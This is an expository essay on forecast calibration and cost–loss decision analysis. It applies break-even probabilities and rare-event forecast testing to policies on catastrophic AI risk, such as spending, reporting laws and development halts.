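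A forecast record can also contain much less independent evidence than its size suggests. Each month's outlooks contained 2,856 probabilities for cool or dry outcomes alone, covering 102 areas and 14 forecast periods. But a forecast map rarely had more than three main features, so forecasts for neighbouring areas tended to be right or wrong together. Successive months also resembled each other.

Even a long record helps only if future forecasts err in the same way as past ones. Wilks compares the user to a gambler who assumes two dice are fair when one has a second six in place of its three, making the average throw 7.5 instead of 7. Knowing about the odd die is worth money to the gambler only while that die stays in the game. If the American forecasters had read the paper and corrected their cool bias themselves, a user who kept applying the formula would have corrected it twice.

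*On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) measured how much recalibrating forecasts can reduce losses. The study used ECMWF's 51-run ensemble to issue green, yellow, amber or red warnings of heavy rain in Devon. It estimated the relation between forecasts and rain from 324 twelve-hour periods in one winter and tested it on 278 periods in the next, updating it along the way. It calculated losses from a hypothetical table for a typical user, in which full protection costs 25 units and the heaviest rain causes 100 units of damage to someone who took no precautions.

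The raw ensemble was miscalibrated and gave heavy rain too high a probability. Warnings based on it led to higher losses than warnings based on recalibrated probabilities. Base rates alone did worst, so the unreliable ensemble was still better than no forecast. Economou and colleagues also tried a table of losses for a forecaster who is embarrassed by false alarms and missed events. Recalibration then helped much less, because the same errors less often moved the probability across one of that forecaster's thresholds.

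The record had the least data on the heaviest rain, where the stakes were highest. Only 17 of the 324 periods brought more than 30 mm. "More than 30 mm" was the most common prediction among the 51 runs in only one period, and it did rain that hard then. To avoid treating one case as proof, Economou and colleagues add one to every count before calculating frequencies. Their method, applied to the first winter's counts, gives a probability of only about 40% for such rain after the strongest possible forecast. A second correct forecast of this kind, or a single false alarm, would have changed that figure considerably.

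### Seasonal forecasts, from perfect to dangerously useless

There is even less data for recalibrating seasonal forecasts, since thirty years of records contain only thirty summers. Weisheimer and Palmer (2014), in *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts*, consider this too few to recalibrate dependably, and conclude that forecasting centres must aim for probabilities that users can trust without recalibration. They give the example of a farmer who plants a certain crop when the forecast chance of above-average rain exceeds 80%. If above-average rain follows only half of those forecasts, the farmer may lose the whole benefit of the crop.

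Weisheimer and Palmer graded ECMWF's seasonal forecasting system on its calibration, in answer to a question in a British government report about how good seasonal forecasts were on a scale of 1 to 5. They ran the system for every year from 1981 to 2010, as if the future were unknown, and assessed its forecasts of summers and winters two to four months ahead in 21 land regions. The events were seasons in the coldest, warmest, driest or wettest third of the record, so each had a base rate of one third.

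For each region and event, they plotted the observed frequency against the forecast probability and fitted a straight line, giving more weight to probabilities that the system issued often. A slope of 1 means perfect calibration, and a slope of 0 means the event is equally frequent whatever the forecast. They then randomly resampled the data 1,000 times, refitted the line to each sample, and used the middle 75% of the slopes as the range of uncertainty.

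| Class | Description | Slope of the line | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Perfect | Range includes 1 and lies wholly where forecasts add skill | Warm winters in the Sahel |
| 4 | Still very useful | Range is above 0.5 but does not include 1 | Wet summers in East Africa |
| 3 | Marginally useful | Clearly positive, but short of class 4 | Dry winters in West Africa |
| 2 | Not useful | Indistinguishable from 0 | Dry summers in southern Europe |
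| 1 | Dangerously useless | Negative | Dry summers in northern Europe |

Temperature forecasts did well, with class 4 the most common and many regions in class 5. The only failure was the forecast for cold winters in northern Asia, which was in class 2. Rainfall forecasts did worse. Class 3 was the most common, although class 5 came second, and forecasts for northern Europe and parts of North America were in class 1. Location mattered as much as the variable. Nearly all temperature forecasts for the tropics were in the top two classes, while those for European winters were all in class 3.

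A negative slope is dangerous because the event becomes less likely as the forecast probability rises. Suppose the slope is −0.5, and the event follows 20% of the 60% forecasts and 45% of the 10% forecasts. A user with a cost–loss ratio of 0.4 would wrongly protect when the risk is 20% and wrongly do nothing when it is 45%.

Weisheimer and Palmer describe a class 2 system as one that would never lead to poor decisions. This is true if its probabilities stay close to one third, like Ann's constant 30%. If they stray, the system can lead to poor decisions too. The same user would protect after a forecast of 60%, even though the event would still happen only 33% of the time.

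They would also give a 5 to a system that nearly always states the base rate, provided users can rely on the rare forecasts that differ from it. Such a system would have a Brier skill score close to zero. The grade still makes sense for someone deciding whether to act on an unusual warning, because only those rare forecasts can change what the user does.

### What a forecaster can promise to unknown users

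A weather service doesn't know its users' thresholds, so it can't check whether its errors put forecasts on the wrong side of them. Computer scientists have recently developed measures of calibration for this situation, each corresponding to a different guarantee to users.

Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss is the most that any user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 could gain per forecast by using the observed frequencies instead of the stated probabilities. The loss is zero only for perfectly calibrated forecasts, and it is never more than twice the expected calibration error.

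The calibration decision loss can be far smaller than the expected calibration error. Suppose a forecaster makes 10,000 forecasts, using 100 different probabilities equally often, and each is one percentage point too high. The expected calibration error is 0.01, but the calibration decision loss is at most 0.0008, because any one user's threshold lies between the stated and true probabilities for only about one forecast in a hundred. If the forecaster instead always says 99% about something that always happens, the expected calibration error is again 0.01, but a user with a threshold between 99% and 100% makes the wrong decision every time, so the calibration decision loss is about as large as the expected calibration error.

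Kleinberg and colleagues introduced U-calibration, a weaker guarantee. Its error is the most that any user could lose by following the forecasts instead of the base rate. Hu and Wu show the difference with a forecaster who says 3/4 before every event and 1/4 before every non-event, when events come half the time. A user with a cost–loss ratio between 1/4 and 3/4 makes perfect decisions. A user with a ratio of 0.2 protects every time and pays 0.2L, the same as when following the base rate. No user does worse than with the base rate, so the U-calibration error is zero. But the user with a ratio of 0.2 could pay only 0.1L on average by learning that "1/4" means "never", so the calibration decision loss is large.

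The next table compares four forecasters, counting only users who must choose whether to protect. The figures are averages per forecast for the worst-placed user.

| Forecaster | Most a user loses against the base-rate strategy | Most a user would gain from relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 30% every night, with frost on 30% of nights | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 before every event, 1/4 before every non-event | 0 | 0.125L |
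| 0% or 100%, right four times in five | 0.1L | 0.1L |
| 49.99% before every rainy day, 50.01% before every dry day | 0.25L | 0.5L |

*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain slightly above 50% on every dry day and slightly below 50% on every wet day. It rains on half of the days, so the forecasts are within 0.01 percentage points of a perfectly calibrated 50%. But a person who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% will carry it on every dry day and never have it when it rains.

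This forecaster scores as almost perfect on two related measures, smooth calibration error and distance to calibration. Distance to calibration is how far, on average, the forecasts would have to move to become calibrated. Smooth calibration error adds up the forecaster's errors with weights that can change only gradually from one probability to the next, so opposite errors at nearly equal probabilities cancel. These measures suit developers of machine-learning models, who don't want a change in a forecast's fourth decimal place to alter the assessment. Such a change can alter the expected calibration error, which rises from zero to about 50 percentage points when a constant 50% forecast is nudged to this forecaster's two numbers.

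A small distance to calibration therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss for a user whose threshold is close to the forecasts. Hartline and colleagues propose adding random noise to the forecasts before publishing them. Noise much larger than the 0.02-point difference would make the forecasts before wet and dry days hard to tell apart, so the user would again have roughly a calibrated 50% forecast. Suitable noise reduces the largest decision loss to the order of √ε, where ε is the distance to calibration.

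Forecasters can achieve some forms of calibration without knowing anything about the weather. As Hu and Wu recount, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who sees only past outcomes can become calibrated in the long run, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes to prevent it. The forecaster has to randomise, because otherwise the opponent could arrange a dry day whenever the forecast chance of rain was above 50% and a wet day whenever it was not. Good calibration alone is therefore no evidence that a forecaster understands what causes the event.

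*Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest method of this kind. It limits every user's total extra loss, compared with always forecasting the base rate, to roughly the square root of the number of forecasts. The limit is much lower for users whose losses change smoothly with the forecast. The average extra loss per forecast therefore shrinks towards zero as outcomes accumulate, but the method gives no useful guarantee for a single forecast.

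Individual forecasts can be absurd while the guarantee holds. Frongillo and colleagues analyse an earlier method, from Kleinberg and colleagues, on a sequence in which the event never happens. If the sequence has 10,000 rounds, each forecast from round 2 to round 101 has at least a 12% chance of giving the event a probability of 100%.

### One decision and one threshold

A government considering one precaution can use a much less well calibrated forecast than a weather service must provide for all its users. The government has only one cost–loss ratio, so the individual probabilities can be badly wrong as long as they fall on the right side of it. This is the same test that applies to the town's yes/no flood warnings.

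How much forecast error is acceptable depends on the gap between the forecast and the precaution's break-even probability. If a forecaster puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5%, a precaution with a break-even probability of 0.1% would still be justified even if the forecast overstated the risk almost fiftyfold. For a precaution with a break-even probability of 4%, an overstatement by a third would be enough to reverse the decision.

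The forecast itself can't show whether the true probability is above or below the threshold. Weisheimer and Palmer note that a single probability forecast can't, in general, be verified or refuted. A 5% forecast, for example, is compatible with the event happening or not happening. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and one forecast can belong to many sets.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that two calibrated forecasters can give 60% and 30% chances of rain for the same day. Suppose the first knows only that it is November, when it rains on 60% of days, and the second knows only that the wind is from the east, when it rains on 30% of days. A user with a cost–loss ratio of 0.45 would protect on the first forecast but not on the second. Only a record of November days with an east wind could show which action is cheaper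 on such days.

Good calibration over a large set of forecasts can also hide errors in a small part of it. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a model that predicts disease accurately across a population but wrongly for patients with an unusual medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figures. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within each of many chosen groups, but checking it requires outcomes from every group. Forecasts of catastrophe would be a small group within an AI forecaster's record, so a good overall record could hide large errors in them.

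## Costs, losses and break-even probabilities for AI precautions

The break-even probability equals C/L only if protection works completely and has no side effects. Salt that prevents half of the crashes, or a safety rule that creates a danger of its own, needs a more general formula. It starts from the same expense table, with a separate letter for each outcome:

| | The event comes | The event does not come |
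|---|---|---|
| Protect | a | b |
| Do not protect | c | d |

Protecting is cheaper on average when pa + (1 − p)b < pc + (1 − p)d. Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = (b − d) / [(b − d) + (c − a)]

Here b − d is the amount wasted on protection if the event doesn't happen, and c − a is the net saving from protection if it does. In Richardson's version of the table, a and b both equal C, c equals L and d equals 0, so the formula reduces to C/L.

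Halving the protectable loss doubled the highway engineer's break-even probability to 25%. If the £20,000 of salt also did £10,000 of damage to cars and bridges, a would rise to £110,000 and b to £30,000, and the break-even probability would rise to 37.5%. If salt made icy roads more dangerous, c − a would be negative. Salting would then leave the engineer worse off on both frosty and mild nights, so no probability of frost could justify it.

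Most AI precautions are meant to make a catastrophe less likely, and would do little to soften one that happened. Such a precaution is worth its cost when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than C/L, where L is now the whole loss. If it removes a share e of the existing risk p and adds a new risk q, the condition is roughly:

p > (C/L + q) / e

When a precaution adds no new risk (q = 0), its break-even probability is C/(eL), where eL is the protectable loss. A precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss and removes half of the risk breaks even at a probability of 0.2%. If it also adds half a percentage point of new risk, it breaks even at 1.2%. If it adds as much risk as it removes, it never breaks even.

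A forecast of catastrophe is therefore not enough to decide whether to adopt a policy. Two people may both put the risk at 10% and disagree about a safety rule with a C/L of 0.1%, because one thinks it would remove a fifth of the risk and the other thinks it would remove a thousandth. A third person who puts the risk at 0.6% and thinks the rule would remove a fifth of it should support the rule.

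### How much difference a precaution makes

Nobody has measured e or q for an AI policy. The available numbers come from models that assume a level of danger. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company over the 18 months in which its systems go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The company uses half of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Gan assumes a 75% probability that this allocation leads to catastrophe. Shifting computing power from customers to safety research lowers the probability to 51% and reduces the services customers receive over those months by 11.5%. If the starting risk is 25%, the same reduction in services lowers it to 14%. The risk falls by 24 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second, so even people who accept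 the model need a forecast of the starting risk to know how much the policy achieves.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper on treaties between countries, reports a far larger effect. It estimates the probability of catastrophe at 80% if the countries race and 6.7% if both keep to a 24-month pause. Assuming that the same development would take 36 months at full speed instead of 18 raises these figures to 87% and 26.1%, which roughly quadruples the risk that remains after the pause.

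A pause can also raise the risk. Gan distinguishes the danger that builds up over time, because a capable system has new chances to do harm every month, from the danger that comes with each increase in capability. Waiting adds to the first and reduces the second only if researchers learn something in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines the case where they learn nothing. The company's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so afterwards it gets through the remaining dangerous stages faster, which can make up for the time spent waiting. In the paper's scenario, this happens only if the pause begins before month 12.8. A later pause raises the risk, so expecting a catastrophe gives people no additional reason to support it.

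Slowing down could also backfire for a different reason. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a model in which faster technological progress reduces existential risk, or at least doesn't increase it, because it brings safety sooner. Safety research may have side effects too. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, selfish developers who want to survive may still take larger risks than would be good for humanity, so giving them better safety techniques may not always lower the overall risk. Neither effect has been measured, but the possibility of such effects shows why q belongs in the formula.

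### Jones's budget for a 1% risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has made the best-known attempt to work out how much a society should pay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, builds the calculation as follows:

- American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption.
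- The danger comes once, at the end of ten years. A 40-year-old with 40 years left to live will then have 30 left, worth $7.5 million. After discounting at 1% a year, this is worth about 120 years of consumption today.
- If nobody spends anything on prevention, the risk of extinction is 1%. Removing all of it would be worth 1.2 years of consumption to each person. Only half of it is removable, and that half is worth 0.6 years.
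- Spending has diminishing returns. The first full year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, a second year's GDP removes half of what is left, and so on.

Jones's solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% and 23.2% if it is 2%.

Because all the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk between 0 and 2% and most of the other inputs over wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did too little to reduce it. At the baseline settings, for example, Jones would spend nothing if the risk were 0.1%, or if spending could remove only a tenth of a 1% risk.

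None of this gives any weight to future generations. When Jones adds one future generation the same size as the present one, the best share rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

### A check on the sums

These shares look far too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of consumption. Removing the entire risk would be worth only 1.2 years of consumption, and this budget removes a third of the risk, which is worth 0.4 years.

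The working paper's formula seems to count ten years of the spending's effect but only one year of its cost. If it counted all ten years of cost, the same assumptions would give a best budget of zero at a risk of 1%, and spending would become worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. Most of the simulated runs would also give a best budget of zero. Including one future generation triples the loss, which lowers the 2.4% threshold to about 0.8%.

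Information security offers another check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's result that, under broad assumptions, the best budget for protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Jones's removable risk is worth 0.6 years of consumption, so the limit is about 0.22 years, or 2.2% of GDP a year for a decade, however effective the spending is.

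Jones's comparison with Covid-19 shows that whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on how many years it lasts. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at 180 years of consumption, eliminating that risk was worth 0.54 years, so giving up 0.04 years was worthwhile if it prevented even a tenth of the deaths. Ten years of the same sacrifice would have added up to 0.4 years, and would have had to prevent about three-quarters of the deaths to be worthwhile.

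Jones's starting point still holds after the correction. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to someone who values their life at $10 million. But that is the value of removing the whole risk, so a government also has to know how much of the risk its spending would remove.

### A break-even table for spending

Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs a tenth of a year's consumption in total. The loss is 120 years of consumption, so the cost–loss ratio (C/L) is about 0.083%. Dividing this ratio by the share of the risk that the spending removes gives the break-even probability.

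| Share of the risk removed | 0.1% of GDP for ten years | 1% of GDP for ten years | 5% of GDP for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 0.017% | 0.17% | 0.83% |
| A twentieth | 0.17% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| A hundredth | 0.83% | 8.3% | 42% |

Under Jones's assumptions about diminishing returns, spending 1% of GDP for ten years removes about a thirtieth of the risk and has a break-even probability of 2.5%. The table follows Jones in treating GDP and consumption as equal, but American GDP per person is about 50% higher than consumption per person. If people paid for the whole programme by consuming less, every break-even probability would therefore rise by about half.

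The break-even probability rises fiftyfold down each column. Forecasts of AI catastrophe also differ widely, but the effectiveness of the spending matters just as much for this decision, and people argue about it much less. Effectiveness is also harder to estimate for spending on this scale. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, whereas one estimate puts global spending on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020 at about $50 million.

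That estimate appears in *The Economics of p(doom)* by Growiec and Prettner (2026), who conclude that the world is investing far too little. They ask what share of consumption people should be willing to give up every year, forever, to be certain that AI turns out well. They find that the share is at least 10%, even with a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. But this is the amount people should give up for certainty, which no safety programme offers. To turn it into a budget, they would need an estimate of e.

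### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost–benefit analysis supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks, even without the appeal many advocates make to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They consider a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

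Shulman and Thornley project that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine, so the package would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They then discount this at 7% a year, as if all the benefit came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive.

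Several of these choices are deliberately unfavourable to the package. With a life valued at $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which the authors think more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

The weak point of this estimate is the size of the risk reduction. At a cost of $400 billion, the package breaks even if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe in the next decade by about 1 in 1,600. Shulman and Thornley say that a reduction of 1 in 1,000 is a low bar and seems plausible. It may well be, but they give no measurement of it.

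The package's success is also weak evidence about AI, which accounts for up to $10 billion of the cost. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley calculate that those measures would pay for themselves just by preventing pandemics about as bad as Covid-19. Such pandemics have come roughly once a century, so the calculation can use an observed base rate, which AI catastrophes lack.

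On their figures, the $10 billion for AI would break even if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. They use a published estimate that puts the risk from AI at 10% over a century, or about 1% a decade, so the money would have to remove about a 700th of the risk. On Jones's curve, $10 billion would remove only about a 9,000th, and the programme would not break even. But Jones chose that curve for budgets of whole percentage points of GDP. In a field as small as AI safety, the first few billion dollars might reduce the risk much more than the curve implies, or they might pay for research that makes no difference.

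### Reporting duties

Some AI laws cost so little that the size of the loss hardly matters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

Suppose that complying with both laws costs developers a total of $100 million a year, or $1 billion over a decade. If the loss to 330 million Americans is valued at 120 years of consumption each, it comes to about $2,200 trillion. The laws would break even if they lowered the probability of catastrophe by one in 2.2 million. If the risk is 1%, they would have to reduce it by one part in 22,000. If compliance cost ten times as much, they would have to reduce it by one part in 2,200.

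Whether these laws guard against catastrophe therefore depends on whether they lower the risk at all, much more than on the size of the compliance bill. An incident report prevents harm only if a regulator, the company or somebody else acts on it. The duties could also increase the risk, for example if safety researchers spent their time on paperwork or if officials took a published framework as proof of safety. With C/L this small, an added risk of one in a million would add an expected loss larger than the whole compliance bill. Supporters and opponents both need evidence on whether the reports would change anybody's decisions, and whether for better or worse.

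### A halt to development

A halt costs far more, because people would go without the benefits AI would have brought. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polls in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on both computing power and research into better algorithms. The paper expresses the hope that the research restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI. That may be right about other fields of research, but the cost of a halt also includes the economic growth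 and medical advances that superintelligence might have brought.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction. In the simpler of its two models, AI raises the growth of consumption to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of human extinction. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to the average American, or six times what that person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so people should use it. If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and they should stop at once. Jones calls both of these risks "completely made up", but they show how abruptly the answer can change.

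As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to extra consumption, and eventually further growth from AI no longer justifies the risk of extinction. When that happens depends on risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If doubling a person's consumption is equally valuable however rich they are (a risk-aversion coefficient of 1), people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a 33% total risk of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. With a coefficient of 3, the total risk worth taking is 2%.

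In Jones's other model, people face a one-time risk when they adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking, which is also the break-even probability for a permanent halt.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI makes consumption unlimited | AI raises growth to 10% and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

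With a coefficient of 2 or 3, the benefit a person can get from consumption has an upper limit, and Americans are already fairly close to it. Even unlimited wealth would therefore justify only slightly more risk than 10% growth does. The benefit of longer life has no such limit, so an AI that doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years would be worth a risk of more than one in four. The case for a halt thus depends more on whether AI would extend people's lives than on how rich it would make them.

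Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could give them 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching it raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years of life, the risk would have to be below 33%.

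At the opposite extreme, Growiec and Prettner would accept a one-off extinction risk of no more than 0.28%, assuming a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5 and AI that raises growth to 30% a year. (One passage of their paper misprints this as 0.0028%.) The difference comes largely from how much they assume life is worth. They measure consumption as a multiple of a bare minimum, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones. With Jones's value, their formula would give a limit of about 16%.

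All of these limits assume that the choice is between adopting AI now and never adopting it, and that a halt removes the whole risk. If one country stopped and another carried on, the halt might remove little of the risk. A temporary halt would only postpone the benefits, so its cost would be much lower. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or about 0.75% of the world's population each year. If a successful superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, each year of delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it allowed. In most of the cases Bostrom examines where waiting helps, the best delay is less than ten years. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

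### Objections to pricing the loss

The value of a life in these calculations comes from studies of small risks. Shulman and Thornley explain that economists measure how much people will pay, or how much extra salary they demand, for a change of about one in 10,000 in their chance of dying in a given year. Jones applies the resulting figure of $10 million per life to a risk a hundred times larger. But someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid the large one. If the right figure were $5 million, every break-even probability for spending would double. That could reverse the decision on a programme costing 1% of GDP, but probably not on a reporting duty.

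A deeper objection is that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths it involves. In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everybody dies is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, and Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. Bostrom's sum likewise gives equal value to a 97% risk of extinction and a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the survivors 1,400 years each, though few people would consider these options about equally good. Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason for the difference, which is that a population can recover from individual deaths through reproduction but can't recover from losing everyone at once.

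Accepting this objection makes L larger, which strengthens the case for precaution, but it also makes L hard to limit. Shulman and Thornley argue that if the loss of all future generations counts in full, governments should impose extreme costs on people today for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They recommend that governments keep to the conventional method and pay for further precautions only where citizens are willing.

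People also care about things that life-year counts leave out. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader mentioned wanting one's children to be happy, the world not to end and to live in a world one understands. The reply was that people do have such preferences, but some of them favour speed. Parents who worry about their children may want to wait, while adults whose own parents are old or ill may want superintelligence sooner.

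An average value of life also hides disagreement about who should take the gamble. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and might reasonably accept risks that rich people would refuse. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the decision, and suspect these people are unusually willing to take risks.

When a government decides whether to fund a precaution, it implicitly puts a price on the loss, even if it refuses to state one. Suppose a $10 billion programme is estimated to lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. It would save 33,000 American lives on average, at about $300,000 each. Officials who accept that estimate but reject the programme as too expensive are valuing a life at less than a twentieth of what American agencies use for road safety. Others may reject the programme because they doubt it would reduce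 the risk by that much, and a different value of life would not change their minds.

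## Testing forecasts of rare events

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 1% when it is really 0.1%. A user with a cost–loss ratio of 0.5% would then buy protection that costs five times what it saves on average. Yet the error adds only 0.000081 to the forecaster's expected Brier score, less than the 0.0001 added by giving a fair coin a 51% chance of landing heads. An average score mostly reflects how well forecasters judge events that could easily go either way. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that averaging over questions with very different base rates hides skill on the rare ones.

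The main alternative is the logarithmic score, in which a forecaster's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The penalty for a forecast of 1% is 4.6 points if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. Under this score, the tenfold overstatement adds about as much to the average penalty as giving a fair coin a 56% chance of heads, so it is easier to notice, but still not easy.

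### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use a thought experiment to argue that no track record could show that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities, but while F reports them exactly, G reports 1% for any event less likely than that, even one with a one-in-a-million chance. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

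The numbers come from comparing G's small disadvantage with the luck in both scores. Write ε for G's minimum forecast, here 0.01.

- G misstates the probability only when it is below ε, which is true of a share ε of the events.
- On those events, G's expected score is worse by an amount proportional to ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the gaps are proportional to ε² and ε³.
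- Luck gives each score a variance of about 0.1 per event, so an average over N events has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N).
- This standard deviation must be smaller than the gap. N therefore has to be around 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, or 10⁸ and 10¹².

These are orders of magnitude and leave out the constants. The calculations below are new, not Narayanan and Kapoor's, and start by filling in those constants.

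- Under the logarithmic score, G's expected loss relative to F on an event with a true probability p below ε is about p ln(p/ε) − p + ε. This averages ε/4 over such events and ε²/4, or 0.000025, over all events.
- Under the Brier score the loss is (ε − p)². This averages ε²/3 over such events and ε³/3, or 0.00000033, over all events.
- The variance v of a single score is 0.25 for the logarithmic score and 0.039 for the Brier score.
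- A 95% chance of F winning requires a gap of 1.645 standard deviations. The difference between two independent averages has a variance of 2v/N, so N = 2v × (1.645/gap)².

The results are 2.2 billion forecasts for the logarithmic score and 1.9 trillion for the Brier score. The argument is therefore slightly stronger, on its own assumptions, than Narayanan and Kapoor present it.

### Giving both forecasters the same questions

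The most important assumption is that F and G predict different events. Most of the luck in their scores comes from which events happen to occur. In a forecasting tournament, people usually answer the same questions, so this luck affects everyone alike. If F and G did too, they would give identical answers to 99 questions out of 100 and get identical scores on them, so only the remaining questions would add noise to the comparison.

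On one of those questions, under the logarithmic score, G does worse than F by about ε − p if the event doesn't happen and better by ln(ε/p) if it does. Over all questions, the difference in scores has a variance of about ε²/4, which happens to equal the gap. The number of questions needed is therefore 1.645² × 4/ε², or about 108,000. Under the Brier score, the variance is about ε⁴/3 and the number needed is 1.645² × 3/ε², or about 81,000.

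If the evaluator asks only about events with true probabilities below 1%, every question helps to distinguish the two, and the evaluator needs only a hundredth as many questions.

| Test | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, all probabilities | 2.2 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| Same events, all probabilities | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same events, probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

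The last row is approximate because 1,000 such questions would produce only about five events. A calculation that accounts for the small number of events gives F a 93% chance, rather than 95%, of having the better logarithmic score after 1,000 questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's worry does hold for records that mix rare events with everyday ones, as most do. They assume that F makes no mistakes, but if F's forecasts of everything above 1% were off by just 0.06 percentage points, F's expected Brier score would be worse than G's. A longer record would then only strengthen the false impression that G was better. To learn how well someone judges small risks, an evaluator has to score questions about them separately.

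### Three hundred questions and no event

An evaluator can also test a forecaster without comparing them to a rival. Suppose that G gives 1% on each of 300 separate questions, that the true chances are close to zero, and that none of the events happens. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing no events would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. By the usual 5% standard, this result counts against G. If one event had happened, the evaluator would need about 475 questions to reach the same standard.

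The number of event-free questions needed to count against a forecast is about 3 divided by the stated probability, which is 60 for a forecast of 5% and 3,000 for a forecast of 0.1%. The same rule, with the cost–loss ratio in place of the stated probability, gives the number of event-free cases a user needs before giving up protection. Someone with a ratio of 0.1% would want about 3,000 similar cases without an event.

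Evidence against a 1% chance does not show that the chance is as low as one in a million. If the true chance were 0.1%, there would still be a 74% chance of seeing no events in 300 questions.

The questions also have to be independent of each other. Wilks's seasonal forecasts for neighbouring areas were not, and questions about AI could be even less so. If 300 companies use the same AI model, a year without a disaster at any of them is closer to one observation than to 300.

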